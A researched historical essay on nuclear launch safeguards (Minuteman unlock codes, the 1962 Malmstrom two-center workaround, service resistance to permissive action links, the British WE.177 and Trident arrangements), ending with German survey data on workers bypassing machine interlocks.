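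A sleeping officer left his colleague alone with the controls for hours. Blair and Brewer (1977) wrote in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* that, without strict safeguards, one person could arm an entire squadron of 50 missiles. Launching them was much harder because the keys were locked up, the switches were far apart and other crews could veto a launch. SAC therefore had reason to call the possibility remote, but it still had to remove it. The Association of Air Force Missileers says the modification allowed "the nuclear safety experts" to authorize sleep underground again.

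The modification included tamperproof seals, which reveal a breach only after it has happened. The new panel could prevent a breach because it required an unlock code from outside. On February 12, 1976, Boeing received approval to produce the panel. Officers began sleeping underground in July 1977, according to Anderson and Barnett, and SAC made the crew cuts between October 1, 1977, and March 31, 1978.

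The unlock code did more than the staffing plan required. A second combination lock on the enable switch, with each officer knowing only one combination, would have been enough to stop a lone officer. The unlock code also stopped both members of a crew acting together, any group of crews, and anyone who captured them. The passage Blair quotes from SAC's 1977 history does not explain why SAC chose the stronger measure.

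The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Missile Combat Crews* gives a more favorable reason for the 24-hour tours, saying that they lessened fatigue and made schedules more regular. Manson welcomed the tours. But the time a crew spent underground rose by as much as 60 percent, and a 1980 thesis that Anderson and Barnett summarize found that launch officers' attitudes toward their work schedule had declined significantly. In their own study, Anderson and Barnett found that Rivet Save had made no significant difference to officers' grades in the graduate courses the Air Force offered at missile bases.

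### Terrorists or payroll

In his 2004 column, Blair described the warnings about terrorists he had given in letters and in his article with Brewer, then wrote, "The locks were activated in 1977." Most readers would take him to mean that the warnings caused the change, though he did not say so. In 2015 he attributed the change to SAC's wish to save money on crews and did not mention his warnings.

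The article does make a strong case for a lock. Members of the public could visit a working launch control center by giving only a name and a social security number, which the Air Force usually did not check. The size of the room limited each party to about eight people, but no known rule stopped several parties from visiting different centers in the same squadron at once. The instructions for arming and launching the missiles were unclassified, so intruders could have rehearsed them. Armed help would have taken hours to arrive, and Blair and Brewer thought launch crews could no more fight off a takeover alone than airline crews could stop a hijacking. They wrote that a coded lock would prevent intruders from launching anything, though it would not keep them out of the room.

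The article cannot have led to the new panel, however. It appeared in September 1977, two months after officers began sleeping underground, and it mentioned that the Air Force was already installing a version of the lock, which it called the "Permissive Enable System". It also quoted a congressman named Ottinger, who had warned a House committee in March 1976 that protections for nuclear weapons were inadequate. Boeing had received approval to build the panel a month before that warning.

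Blair's letters are harder to rule out. He wrote them after leaving the Air Force in 1974, the year headquarters authorized Rivet Save. Planning for the program must have begun earlier, so the letters are unlikely to have started it, but they could have influenced its design. Blair and Brewer reported being repeatedly assured that their critique had led to "appropriate actions", but officials refused to describe these actions because the information was sensitive. They may have concerned the lock or only the visitors.

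Strategic Air Command's chronology is also slightly inconsistent. The entry for 1974 places the planned change in the launch control panel, where the crew gives the launch command, while the entries for 1976 and 1977 place it in the launch enable panel. This may be loose wording, or engineers may have redesigned the safeguard while Blair was writing his letters, although no published document connects any such redesign to the letters.

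Blair's 2004 and 2015 accounts therefore conflict only if the 2004 one is a claim about why the Air Force added the lock. Terrorism was a good reason to want a lock, and SAC's staffing plan explains why the Air Force paid for one when it did. The dates and the program's name support the 2015 account. Blair had already mentioned money in a 2008 letter that criticized the Air Force for letting officers nap "for economic reasons".

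The article is also relevant to the dispute about the zeros. Blair recalled in 2004 that it had urged the Air Force to activate "those McNamara locks", but its recommendation was to "install" PALs, and it stated that the launch control centers had none. That statement is evidence that before 1977 the crews had no working lock for SAC to disable, whatever the wheels on the old panel did.

SAC's interests had changed by then. As long as two officers had to stay awake, a code from outside gave SAC nothing it wanted and added another way for an ordered launch to fail. Once the code let one officer sleep, SAC could do the same job with a third fewer crews. Concern about unauthorized launches was much older than Rivet Save, but it had not been enough by itself to get such a code added to Minuteman.

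The two-person rule helped bring about the new lock even though crews were breaking the rule. A commander could overlook a nap, but SAC could not adopt an official schedule that depended on naps until the safety experts agreed. Until then, it had to keep sending a second crew to every site, and the cost of those crews made the lock worth buying.

### Naps since 1977

Officers kept breaking the rules after they were allowed to sleep. Blair (2008) wrote in *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* that some pulled the circuit breakers on their alarms to rest better, and that it was "not rare" for the officer on watch to fall asleep too. He was responding to a magazine article about launch crews, and did not say when or at which bases these episodes happened.

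He also objected to letting one officer sleep at all, because the two-person rule calls for two competent people who are both watching. The Air Force evidently saw no contradiction. Eleven years after SAC began allowing it, Air Force Magazine (1988) assured its readers that wherever someone could get at nuclear weapons, "No one works alone." Airman (2013) mentioned the small bed in the capsule and the officers' alternating sleep as ordinary features of the job.

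Crews who sleep with their alarms disconnected weaken the veto, because they will not send an inhibit command against a lone launch vote. Blair thought that sleep, confusion or sabotage could let a single vote succeed. The unlock code limits this danger in peacetime, since a rogue crew cannot enable its missiles without the code. The veto matters most after headquarters has sent the code, for example if crews disagree about whether an order is valid.

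Blair writes in his letter that launch officers carried guns on duty until the late 1980s, when one of them accidentally fired his at a base in Wyoming. He says members of the squadron, including its commander, tried to cover up the incident and failed. In 2015, Blair cited an Air Force list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They ranged from broken handling equipment to violations of safety rules, some of them intentional. Because the total mixes trivial and serious events, it is a poor guide to how well crews follow the rules.

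### How the codes are held and changed today

Crews still need a code from outside to enable a missile. The consoles that the Air Force installed in the 1990s require both an unlock code from the launch order and a "secure code" in the launch enable panel, according to the enthusiast site Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. This fits the idea that the older panel also stored a secret number, but does not prove it.

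Blair wrote in 2008 that the military had spread the unlock codes widely among its commanders so that an attack on the top headquarters could not prevent a launch. He and Brewer had warned in 1977 that if only the highest authorities could release the weapons, a successful Soviet strike on them might disable the entire retaliatory force. Spreading the codes reduces that risk, but it also lets more people unlock the missiles.

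The Air Force changes the launch and enable codes every year, which used to require a maintenance team at every silo. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the 2014 change covered 150 silos and 15 launch control centers, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Code change* (2014).

In 2024, launch crews sent the new codes to the silos electronically from their launch control centers, the first time this was done across the whole force. Noffsinger (2024) reports for the Air Force in *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* that the upgrade enabling this began in 2004. Like Rivet Save, it improved security and saved labor. The old method had left silos open for a combined 1,800 hours a year, and avoiding the visits to 450 silos saved about 70,000 hours of work in four months.

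## Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom during the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1962, fifteen years before SAC took the launch-enable code out of its launch control centers, officers in Montana got around a different control, the requirement that two centers vote before a Minuteman can launch. The Cuban missile crisis was under way, and they had ten missiles nearly ready but only one center to launch them from. Scott Sagan, who studied the crisis in *The Limits of Safety*, calls the episode "a serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules" in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which he wrote with Kenneth Waltz. He adds that someone later altered the evidence to hide the violation from higher authorities.

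Malmstrom Air Force Base, near Great Falls, Montana, got the first Minutemen partly because a flaw in the first stage had cut the missile's range from 6,300 miles to 4,300. That was too short to reach Soviet targets from the California base where the Air Force had meant to put it, and Montana was 600 miles closer. This comes from Hallsell's *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (2021), the fullest published Air Force account of the episode, by the historian of the wing that runs the missiles. According to the Association of Air Force Missileers, the wing had been preparing for its first alerts in 1963 until the crisis brought them forward.

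President Kennedy announced on October 22 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Air Force Systems Command still controlled the unfinished Minuteman sites, but two days later it agreed that SAC would take over every missile that could be fired in an emergency if American forces went to Defense Condition 2, the highest readiness short of a decision to go to war. The Malmstrom wing accepted Alpha Flight, its first ten missiles, before the contractors had finished testing them. The wing's maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead, and one of its weapons specialists later recalled that 16-hour days were normal, including on weekends.

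### Four keys in one room

General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, told the wing commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find out whether he could get all ten missiles ready and to find a way to launch them. Andrus could not meet the two-center rule because, Hallsell writes, the wing had only one center constructed. That wording is probably loose, since *Wing I and 564 SMS Malmstrom AFB, MT, Chronology 1959-2014* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), an appendix to David Stumpf's technical history *Minuteman*, records that builders had finished the wing's last facilities on September 27. Most likely, the other centers had been built but had no working equipment.

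Andrus's men took the essential part of a second center's launch equipment and wired it into the circuits of the first. A double crew of four officers could then turn four keys together in one room, and the missiles would respond as if two centers had sent the launch command. Andrus said he had to "kluge the system", engineers' slang for a clumsy improvised fix. In a memoir that Hallsell quotes, he wrote that he had been in SAC long enough to believe professional airmen could outsmart any weapon system yet invented.

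The first missile went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on October 27, the day Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Air Force accounts disagree on the date. *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis* (Wright, 2003) gives 6:16 p.m., apparently on October 24, and an Air Force Global Strike Command article implies October 26. October 27 has the best support because Stumpf's chronology cites several earlier histories for it. The wing accepted the flight on October 24, which may explain the earliest date.

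According to Hallsell, all ten of Alpha Flight's missiles were on alert five days after the first. By then the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, so most of the flight became ready after the worst of the crisis had passed.

The flight also added very little to what SAC could already do. According to Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, on October 24 the command had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready for use against Soviet targets. Ten Minutemen with one warhead each increased the number of weapons by about a third of one percent, and contractors had to stay at the sites to keep even these on alert. Still, SAC wanted every missile in its inventory on alert, including those set up for training, according to Ritter's *SAC during the 13 Days of the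 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012).

### What still stood in the way of a launch

The improvised arrangement at Malmstrom still took four keys, so a launch required the usual number of people, but they and the equipment were all in one place. Normally, a crew that wanted to launch without an order, or an intruder who had captured the crew's underground room, would need allies in another one. If the equipment of 1962 already had the veto that later handbooks describe, there was also no other crew to use it. The officers did not need a code from outside either.

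Officers had "given themselves the ability to launch unauthorized missile attacks," in Sagan's words. That is accurate, though any two Minuteman crews acting together had the same ability until 1977. Minuteman had no link to Washington that the officers could have broken, although *Military \`bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, Connor's newspaper report of a talk by Sagan, makes it sound as if they had broken one.

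Sagan's account leaves out a precaution at the silos. SAC asked the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division for an immediate technical evaluation of whether the flight could launch by accident. The flight passed, but the wing still had to keep the heavy steel silo lids closed and locked by hand, with the charges that would blow them open disconnected. A missile that ignited by accident would have exploded in its silo, a grave accident given its nuclear warhead, but the warhead would have stayed in Montana.

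If a real launch order had come, maintenance men would have had to reconnect the lids before the officers turned their keys. The journalist Michael Dobbs, whom Hallsell quotes, writes that the maintenance men would then have jumped into a waiting truck and "run like hell." Hallsell calls them a "suicide squad" because an incoming Soviet missile might have killed them even if they had escaped the outgoing American one.

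This is hard to reconcile with Sagan's statement that officers had gained the "independent ability to launch missiles immediately." If the lids stayed disconnected throughout the alert, four rogue officers could have fired the motors but could not have sent a missile to the Soviet Union without help at the silo. Hallsell implies that the lids did stay disconnected, though he doesn't say when they were reconnected. Stumpf's chronology fits Hallsell's account, describing the flight's posture as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert."

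Maggelet may be referring to the precaution when he writes that "there were various means in place to prevent an unauthorized launch" on October 27, 1962, but he does not name those means. The only safeguard he describes is the usual requirement of four officers in two separate centers. Malmstrom had the officers but not the second center, so Maggelet's statement is right only if he means the lids, the four keys or something he has not disclosed.

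People at the time worried more about an accident than about a mutiny. "If we seemed nervous it was only because we were," Andrus wrote, adding that 99 percent certainty was not good enough when the other one percent might start a world war. The worry had a basis in the 1962 crew manual. Blair quotes its warning that a certain alarm meant about half the conditions for launch had been satisfied, and that "a single error or additional malfunction" could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would hold it for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, he writes, SAC's only idea was to park a truck on the silo lid so that the truck would fall in and crush the missile. The edition he cites carries changes dated December 30, 1962, so crews may not have had the warning during the crisis. The manual also covers Minuteman in general, and was presumably written without the extra equipment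 in Alpha's center in mind.

### Who approved it

Sagan's wording suggests that officers in Montana acted on their own. Hallsell's evidence suggests that higher command was involved, since Power had told Andrus to find a way, and Andrus reported to SAC that the new missile had entered the war plan. Ritter, writing for the Air Force's history office, says that "special orders were also handed down to bypass certain safety regulations" so that missiles would be usable. She was writing about SAC's whole missile force, mostly older Atlas and Titan missiles, and does not say who issued the orders or whether they covered the two-center rule at Malmstrom.

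Power therefore asked for the result and probably knew that getting it would mean breaking some rule. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he approved the particular method, which Andrus may have worked out with his own staff.

A later set of U.S. Air Force safety rules, which cites a 1984 Defense Department directive, applies "even during war" but lets a commander deviate from a specific rule in an emergency. The commander still may not use a nuclear weapon before receiving and authenticating an order. Under a provision like that, Andrus could have defended the change as a permitted deviation, because he altered how the missiles could be launched but did not launch any. It is unclear whether the 1962 rules had such a provision. If they did, the officers would have had less reason to hide what they had done.

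### The altered evidence

Sagan alleges in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that when an investigation took place after the crisis, "the evidence was altered" so that higher authorities would not learn what the officers had made possible. Connor reports that Sagan told a conference the same thing in almost the same words.

The passage cites no document for this and does not indicate whether the source was a unit history or an interview. It also does not identify the altered record, the person who changed it or the body that investigated. The conference talk is not independent support, because Sagan was the speaker there too.

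Hallsell does not mention an alteration, or any investigation after the crisis. His evidence for the second set of equipment comes from Andrus's undated memoir, kept in the wing's history office, and from Dobbs's book. For the technical evaluation, he cites SAC's history of the crisis, which SAC completed in 1963 and classified top secret. Burr says the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, waited more than 13 years for the Air Force to answer its request for that history, and another five for a decision on its appeal. So for most of the time Sagan was writing about Malmstrom, outsiders had little to check his account against.

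Hallsell's silence as a base historian is weak evidence that nothing happened. He was writing about land purchases, construction and the missiles' debut, and a falsified record would be less likely than an honest one to reach him. Andrus's openness in his memoir proves little either, because a retired colonel can boast of something his staff once took care to keep out of a report.

A harder problem for Sagan's version is whom the officers were deceiving. Power had ordered Andrus to find a way around the missing center, and SAC had asked for the technical evaluation, so SAC's leaders must have known that Alpha Flight was not a normal installation. The deception would make more sense if the investigators came from outside SAC, or if SAC knew the missiles were usable but had never learned how they had been made so. Either is possible, and either would mean that SAC had given its officers a task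 they could do only by breaking a rule, and then left them to explain the violation.

Sagan's account of the change to the launch equipment is better supported than his claim that officers altered the evidence. The wing's commander described the change himself, and the Air Force now tells the story with some pride, most recently in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022) on the base's website. The claim about altered evidence rests on Sagan's authority. He is a careful historian of these forces and had no obvious reason to invent it, but a charge that officers falsified evidence about nuclear weapons should be supported by a document that others can read.

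### Malmstrom and the eight zeros

The improvised arrangement lasted slightly longer than the crisis is usually said to have lasted. SAC's forces stayed on high alert until November 24. On December 11 SAC declared two flights at Malmstrom, Alpha and Bravo, operational, and Stumpf's chronology dates the start of continuous Minuteman alert to that day. Two flights brought two launch control centers, so the missiles could be launched in the normal way and the extra equipment was no longer needed. Nobody has published the date on which the wing removed it, but it was needed for at most 45 days, for ten missiles.

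The Malmstrom arrangement was a response to an emergency and became unnecessary as soon as technicians finished the next center. But no emergency explains the zeros, which were a standing setting for about seven years on a Minuteman II force that still numbered 450 missiles in 1975.

Malmstrom is nonetheless the clearer case of a workaround. The designers had built a working two-center requirement into the equipment, and officers rewired it so that four people in one room could technically meet the requirement. In the case of the all-zeros code, it is uncertain whether there was ever a working lock to defeat. SAC also printed the zeros in a manual, whereas the officers at Malmstrom, if Sagan is right, took care to leave no record for investigators to find.

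## Armed services that delayed or refused coded locks

In the early 1960s the American services openly argued against putting coded locks on nuclear weapons at all, and in 1966 the Royal Navy did the same in London. At Malmstrom, if Sagan is right, someone deliberately kept people above SAC from learning how its officers had got around a use control. Open resistance can leave a weapon as unprotected as a workaround does, but it lets overseers answer the objection, overrule it or pay for a better device. McNamara could do none of these for Minuteman because he apparently thought its locks were working.

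### Why commanders feared a lock

The services objected that a coded lock might break, and that a Soviet attack might first kill the people who could send the code, leaving the weapons locked. The first objection was easier to answer, because engineers can test a lock's parts and install duplicates.

Blair criticized SAC for decades, but he thought there was a real danger of "decapitation", an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. In his 2014 review of *Command and Control*, he writes that Schlosser had obtained numerous top secret studies of the subject, all of which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could decapitate the United States. Missiles from submarines off the coast could have arrived in six minutes. SAC kept a command post in the air around the clock as a backup, but Blair, who had served in that unit, recalls that nobody had much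 confidence that it would survive or be able to reach the launch crews by radio.

A lock could even have given an enemy a reason to strike first, if a few explosions at headquarters would leave a thousand missiles locked in their silos. The enemy would not have that reason if the crews could launch without those headquarters.

Giving the code to more people makes it more likely that someone who can unlock the missiles survives an attack, but it also raises the risk of misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that only one headquarters holds the code and has a 20 percent chance of surviving. If ten commanders in different places hold it instead, each with the same independent chance of surviving, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one does. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the code in a given year, going from one holder to ten raises the yearly risk of misuse to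 about 1 in 1,000.

The military chose to have many code holders. Blair mentioned this in a 2008 letter, adding that fear of decapitation had earlier led the command to "secretly circumvent" the coding system without the knowledge of the Pentagon or the White House. He was presumably referring to the eight-zeros code, and he again named no source.

A general who holds a code still needs permission to use it, and presidents gave some of that permission in advance. Blair writes that Schlosser obtained documents in which successive presidents granted conditional launch authority to senior and even mid-grade generals and admirals. Kennedy's advisers thought the arrangements he inherited from Dwight Eisenhower were dangerous and recommended ending them. Kennedy worried about going against a revered general, and he neither revoked Eisenhower's letters nor signed new ones. SAC's General Power had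 no doubt that he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with the president. His subordinate General Horace Wade later said he used to worry that Power "could, under certain conditions, launch the force".

Soviet leaders refused to delegate. They dug deep bunkers and built an apparatus known as the "dead hand" to automate retaliation.

Presidents granted advance delegation themselves, so it was not a workaround, but it limited what a lock could achieve. Once generals hold both the codes and the authority to order a launch, a lock no longer guarantees that the president made the decision. Blair wrote in 2008 that in many wartime scenarios the order might have come from a military commander and still have looked lawful to the crews. The lock would still have stopped the crews, or anyone who had captured them, from launching on their own. The fear of losing the national command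 was therefore a sound reason not to keep the code in one place, but a much weaker reason to have no lock at all.

### Fifty missiles at once

The dispute over Minuteman's launch design began before the first missile was in its silo. On November 2, 1960, John Rubel, a research and engineering official in the Defense Department, signed a memorandum about the missile. Five weeks later General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile development, received a paper on the features of Minuteman that concerned the department. The index to the US Air Force's *Fletcher Committee* (1961), a file of declassified papers, lists both documents. McNamara wrote to the Air Force about Minuteman's "flexibility" in April 1961 and about its "flexibility and safety" in July. The Air Force then asked a committee of scientists and officials to study both. James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation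 chaired it, and its members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvard, the CIA and elsewhere.

At the time, SAC could launch Minuteman missiles only a whole squadron of 50 at a time. A president who wanted to fire a few missiles and avoid a full nuclear exchange could not do so, and an accident or a mutiny might send 50 warheads to the Soviet Union. The committee wrote that the usual two-person rule might be enough for bombers, but "the possibility of 50 missiles going at once" called for more than two people.

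The committee's report of September 27, 1961 dealt mostly with what was not known about the launch system. About a thousand wires ran from each launch control center into a network that joined the squadron's 50 missiles, and the committee compared the whole system to one big digital computer. The Air Force had set extremely low limits on the probability of a false launch. The committee wrote that these figures had "very little meaning" because the chance of having overlooked the worst way for the system to fail was much higher.

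The committee was least sure about the launch officers. The Air Force was asking professionals to sit in a confined room and wait to turn a switch, in a post where "the well done job is doing nothing". The committee also distrusted multiplying probabilities. If each of two officers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that both do is 1 in a million only if their failures are independent. People in similar surroundings may not behave independently, and the committee pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts.

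Some of the dangers it found were quite specific:

- If one center sent a launch command and another vetoed it, the missiles stayed primed until someone had done a reset at every silo. In the meantime, one more command from a different center would launch them. "A psychotic can now act effectively," the committee wrote.
- During maintenance, one person could get at the decoder in a silo and learn the launch codes. With enough time, that person could generate two launch commands and fire the entire squadron.
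- Several of the squadron's safety rules would not work until all 50 missiles were in place. The committee called this period "extremely dangerous" and asked for a carefully organized plan. Malmstrom's officers put their first missile on alert in just such a period, 13 months later.

The committee first considered putting at least one person in a hardened room beside every silo. This launch enable officer would have a switch that cut power to the igniter and the silo door, and would restore power only on orders. The Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division, which was developing the missile, objected that staffing 600 silos around the clock would double each missile's operating cost over five years and that the officers would need protection from a nuclear blast. It also argued that people would relax other precautions if they knew someone was standing by at the silo. The committee found this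 last argument questionable but looked for a cheaper remedy.

The committee settled on a launch enable system, in which an officer in the launch control center would use a separate communications network to control a motor at the silo, and the motor would work a switch. While the switch was off, a fault in the launch circuits could not fire the missile. The main parts could go into the first missiles at Malmstrom. The committee also asked for a constant check on the position of the decoder wheel in each missile, and for decoders that would erase their codes if someone opened them.

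The Air Force objected to changes because of cost and, more often, time, but it did not deny the dangers. SAC was due to receive its first missile in July 1962, and a major change could take two years to reach a working squadron. In the US Air Force file, the committee describes the division as cooperative in most respects but "necessarily reluctant to recommend changes". SAC sent messages in December 1961 and January 1962 about how the changes would affect its schedule.

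The division was right to be wary of late changes to a weapon, which can introduce new faults. But the committee thought the Air Force could have included all these safety features two or three years earlier, when it conceived the system. SAC gave its requirements then, but the Defense Department and the president's science advisers, whose requirements would have been very different, apparently did not.

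The department acted on the report. On December 19, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, signed a memorandum to the Air Force on Minuteman's safety and flexibility. The panel of toggle switches in the first launch control centers closely matched the committee's proposal. Crews later became able to send a launch vote to a particular missile.

The enable switch addressed the fear of accidents better than the fear of disloyal officers. The first remaining problem the committee listed was that the switch would be in the same room as the launch officer. It had considered having the wing commander enable all 150 missiles from elsewhere, but thought sabotage would become easier the farther the switch was from the silo. An officer acting without an order could throw the toggle switches, and SAC did not fix this until 1977.

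### From prescribed to permissive

The bombs and short-range missiles in Europe posed a different problem because allied troops handled many of them. Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos, took an early coded lock to Washington and showed it to the congressional committee on atomic energy at a closed hearing. To open the lock, according to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, two people connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit number, of which each knew only two digits. A switch inside the weapon then took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock.

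Everyone at the hearing thought the coded lock essential, but the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Marines, SAC's General Power and NATO's General Norstad all opposed it. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and quicker to use, and they considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them".

The Joint Chiefs had a point about this particular lock. A unit with 20 weapons and one decoder could have spent 50 minutes waiting for switches to turn, time it might not have had under attack. But their general argument was wrong because it treated the number and position of the weapons as fixed. A lock that slows each weapon by two minutes can still increase the number ready for use if it lets more of them survive. After reading the congressional committee's report, Kennedy stopped sending nuclear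 weapons to the NATO allies. Locks later allowed the United States to spread its weapons more widely in Europe while keeping control of them, which made it harder for the Soviet Union to destroy or capture them all quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Soviet preemptive strike on these weapons was a main worry of NATO's officers, while political leaders cared more about keeping absolute control.

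The lock was first called the "prescribed action link". Its sponsors changed "prescribed" to "permissive", which kept the initials, to make it more acceptable to the services. In another version of the story, the original word was "proscribed", meaning forbidden, and the military disliked it. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by an engineer who spent three decades in weapons safety there, uses "prescribed". Sandia designed the locks, and Stevens records that from 1961 it also employed specialists in simulating an adversary.

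PALs spread slowly. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that several kinds of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon still had no PALs. The services needed two more years to equip them all. According to a widely repeated figure, just over half of American nuclear weapons in 1981 still had only mechanical locks, the oldest type, and the last of those stayed in service until 1987. The figure probably refers to weapons that had locks rather than to the whole stockpile, because the warheads on submarine missiles and Minutemen had no locks. Not all of the delay was resistance, since Kennedy's 1962 order covered only weapons for NATO.

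The first locks were slow, as critics fairly complained, but better engineering largely fixed this. The second generation of electrical PALs could receive the code over a wire, which suited weapons carried by aircraft. Later ones also accepted a separate code for training and locked out the user after a limited number of wrong guesses. The newest type has a 12-digit code and disables the weapon after repeated failures. None of these locks is supposed to hold forever, and Blair writes that the government rates every PAL by how long someone would need to get around it.

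The US Navy went the longest without coded locks. Its missile submarines had none until after a commission under President George H. W. Bush recommended them in 1991, and the work was complete by 1997, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007). The Navy keeps a key needed for launch in a safe on the submarine, and nobody on board knows the combination until it arrives with the launch order. The 2007 article calls this device a PAL, although the lock is not in the warhead.

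This arrangement, like SAC's 1977 panel, largely answers the objection that the code might not arrive. When the code is part of the order, a crew will lack it only if the order is missing or garbled, and a crew without a valid order is not supposed to launch anyway. Someone who can send both must still survive, which is why there are several holders.

In the 1990s, Blair writes, a classified Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over the main radio station for sending launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. In response, the Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force did not do the same for Minuteman crews, because a surprise attack might have destroyed the missiles during the delay.

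### The British key and the prime minister's letter

Britain never fitted coded locks to its own bombs. In November 2007, the BBC program *Newsnight* reported that crews armed the WE.177, which the Royal Air Force had from 1966, by turning a bicycle lock key. According to the World Socialist Web Site's summary of the broadcast, the bomb itself had no other security until the last one left service in 1998.

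Procedures did protect the bomb. According to a contributor to *WE177*, an aviation forum thread, the bomb had a single set of keys, but nobody was allowed to be alone near it, and custody passed formally from the store to the loading officer to the aircrew. He also argues that the bomb did not need a "dual key" because it was entirely British. That argument addresses the risk of an ally taking the weapon, but not the risk of someone British misusing it.

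Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, was thinking of that case. In papers that *Newsnight* found in the National Archives, he advised Denis Healey, the defense secretary, that the government would need to know its weapons were under "some form of 'ironclad' control". The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers "may, in difficult circumstances, act in defiance of their clear orders". The government dropped the plan. The World Socialist Web Site is partisan, and its claim that the Kennedy administration put PALs on every American bomb is wrong, but its quotations from the archive are specific enough to check.

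The Navy's reply was a poor argument. Requiring locks for every officer doesn't single anyone out as untrustworthy, and the Navy already had rules based on the same suspicion. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for British policy on nuclear command and control, writes in *United Kingdom* that two authorized operators handle a launch message at every stage on its way from the prime minister. Nobody seems to think that adding a second operator insults the first.

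The Ministry of Defence gave a different reason in 2007, saying that PALs were "not relevant" because launching a Trident missile takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The number of people involved is a real obstacle to one madman, but less of one to a captain whose crew believes him, since most of the sailors who help launch a missile cannot check the order themselves. Their compliance is therefore not independent, which was the Fletcher Committee's objection to simply counting officers.

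Gower gives a much better reason why the British system has no PALs, physical or electronic, which is the policy of "last resort." Britain is small enough for one attack to destroy the government and the means of sending an order, so each new prime minister writes a letter telling the commander of every missile submarine what to do if that happens. A commander who suspects it has happened must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. If it tells him to retaliate, nobody will be left to send him a code. Gower writes that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch.

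The American solution does not work for British submarines because a crew may have to launch without receiving any order. Britain could lock the code in the safe with the letter, but that would only delay a crew willing to break into the safe. A lock that opened automatically after a long enough loss of signals from home would meet the policy, but a broken receiver might open it too. Gower also rules out any control that requires the submarine to transmit a reply, since transmitting could reveal its position. Given the policy, the objection to a lock is sound. Whether the policy is worth the risk of an unauthorized launch is a political question, which the Royal Navy's 1966 reply did not address.

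British submarines used to be ready to fire at short notice. Today their missiles have no targets set and are held at several days' notice, a delay that provides some of the protection a lock would. But only orders and routine maintain that delay, and a prime minister can shorten it in a crisis, when the risk of a mistake is greatest.

None of this reasoning applied to the WE.177, because its aircrew took off from a base that could have received a code along with their orders. American bombers operated with coded switches. Gower thought in 2019 that Britain was extremely unlikely to have such smaller weapons again. But in June 2025 the government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A fighters to carry American B61-12 bombs (Jinks, *Resolution Tempered With Restraint*). American B61s have PALs, so the Royal Air Force will carry bombs with the kind of lock that Britain turned down in 1966.

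## Bypassed safeguards in factories and hospitals

Nobody has published a rate for workarounds in nuclear forces. The known cases, such as the four keys in one room at Malmstrom, became public through memoirs, declassified papers and former officers, and nobody knows how many others never did. In factories and hospitals, people get around safeguards every day and can describe doing so without breaking secrecy laws, so researchers have been able to measure how often it happens.

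### Guards on German machines

Many industrial machines have a door or cover with an interlock, a switch that lets the machine run normally only while the door or cover is shut. In a common type, a piece on the door called the actuator slides into a switch on the frame. Anyone with a spare actuator can leave it in the switch and run the machine with the door open.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied this kind of bypassing for HVBG, the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers. Their short questionnaire went to 940 people, about 65 percent of them inspectors or company safety specialists and the rest participants in the insurers' courses. Inspectors completed their longer one, with the machine's operator if possible, when they found a bypassed device on a routine visit to a metalworking firm. It covered 202 machines.

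On average, the 940 respondents estimated that just under 37 percent of protective devices were bypassed, either permanently or temporarily. The company safety specialists among them estimated just under a third. These figures are opinions, and the actual share can't be calculated from the 202 machines because inspectors recorded only machines with a bypass. An English press release that DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, keeps online gives the 37 percent as a share of machines, but the respondents were estimating the share of devices.

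The 940 respondents most often mentioned time when asked why people bypass guards. Saving time made up 22 percent of their answers, pressure of time or performance 14 percent, and higher output 7 percent. Among the operators of the 202 machines, about a quarter said the bypass made the work faster or more productive, and about as many said it gave them a better view of what the machine was doing. In more than 9 percent of cases, the work required the bypass.

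Bypassing a guard took 12 minutes on average and rarely required a special tool. Interlock manufacturers privately confirmed that they sold far more actuators than switches. In 19 cases, the machine manufacturer's technicians had shown the customer how to bypass the guard, and in ten the machine came with a key, code or other means of doing so. Nearly 60 percent of respondents to the longer questionnaire said their firm tolerated bypassing, and 14 percent said it expected operators to do it.

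The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near accidents. Apfeld and colleagues caution that bypassing did not necessarily cause all of them. They had no matching group of intact machines, and national accident statistics did not record whether anyone had bypassed a guard.

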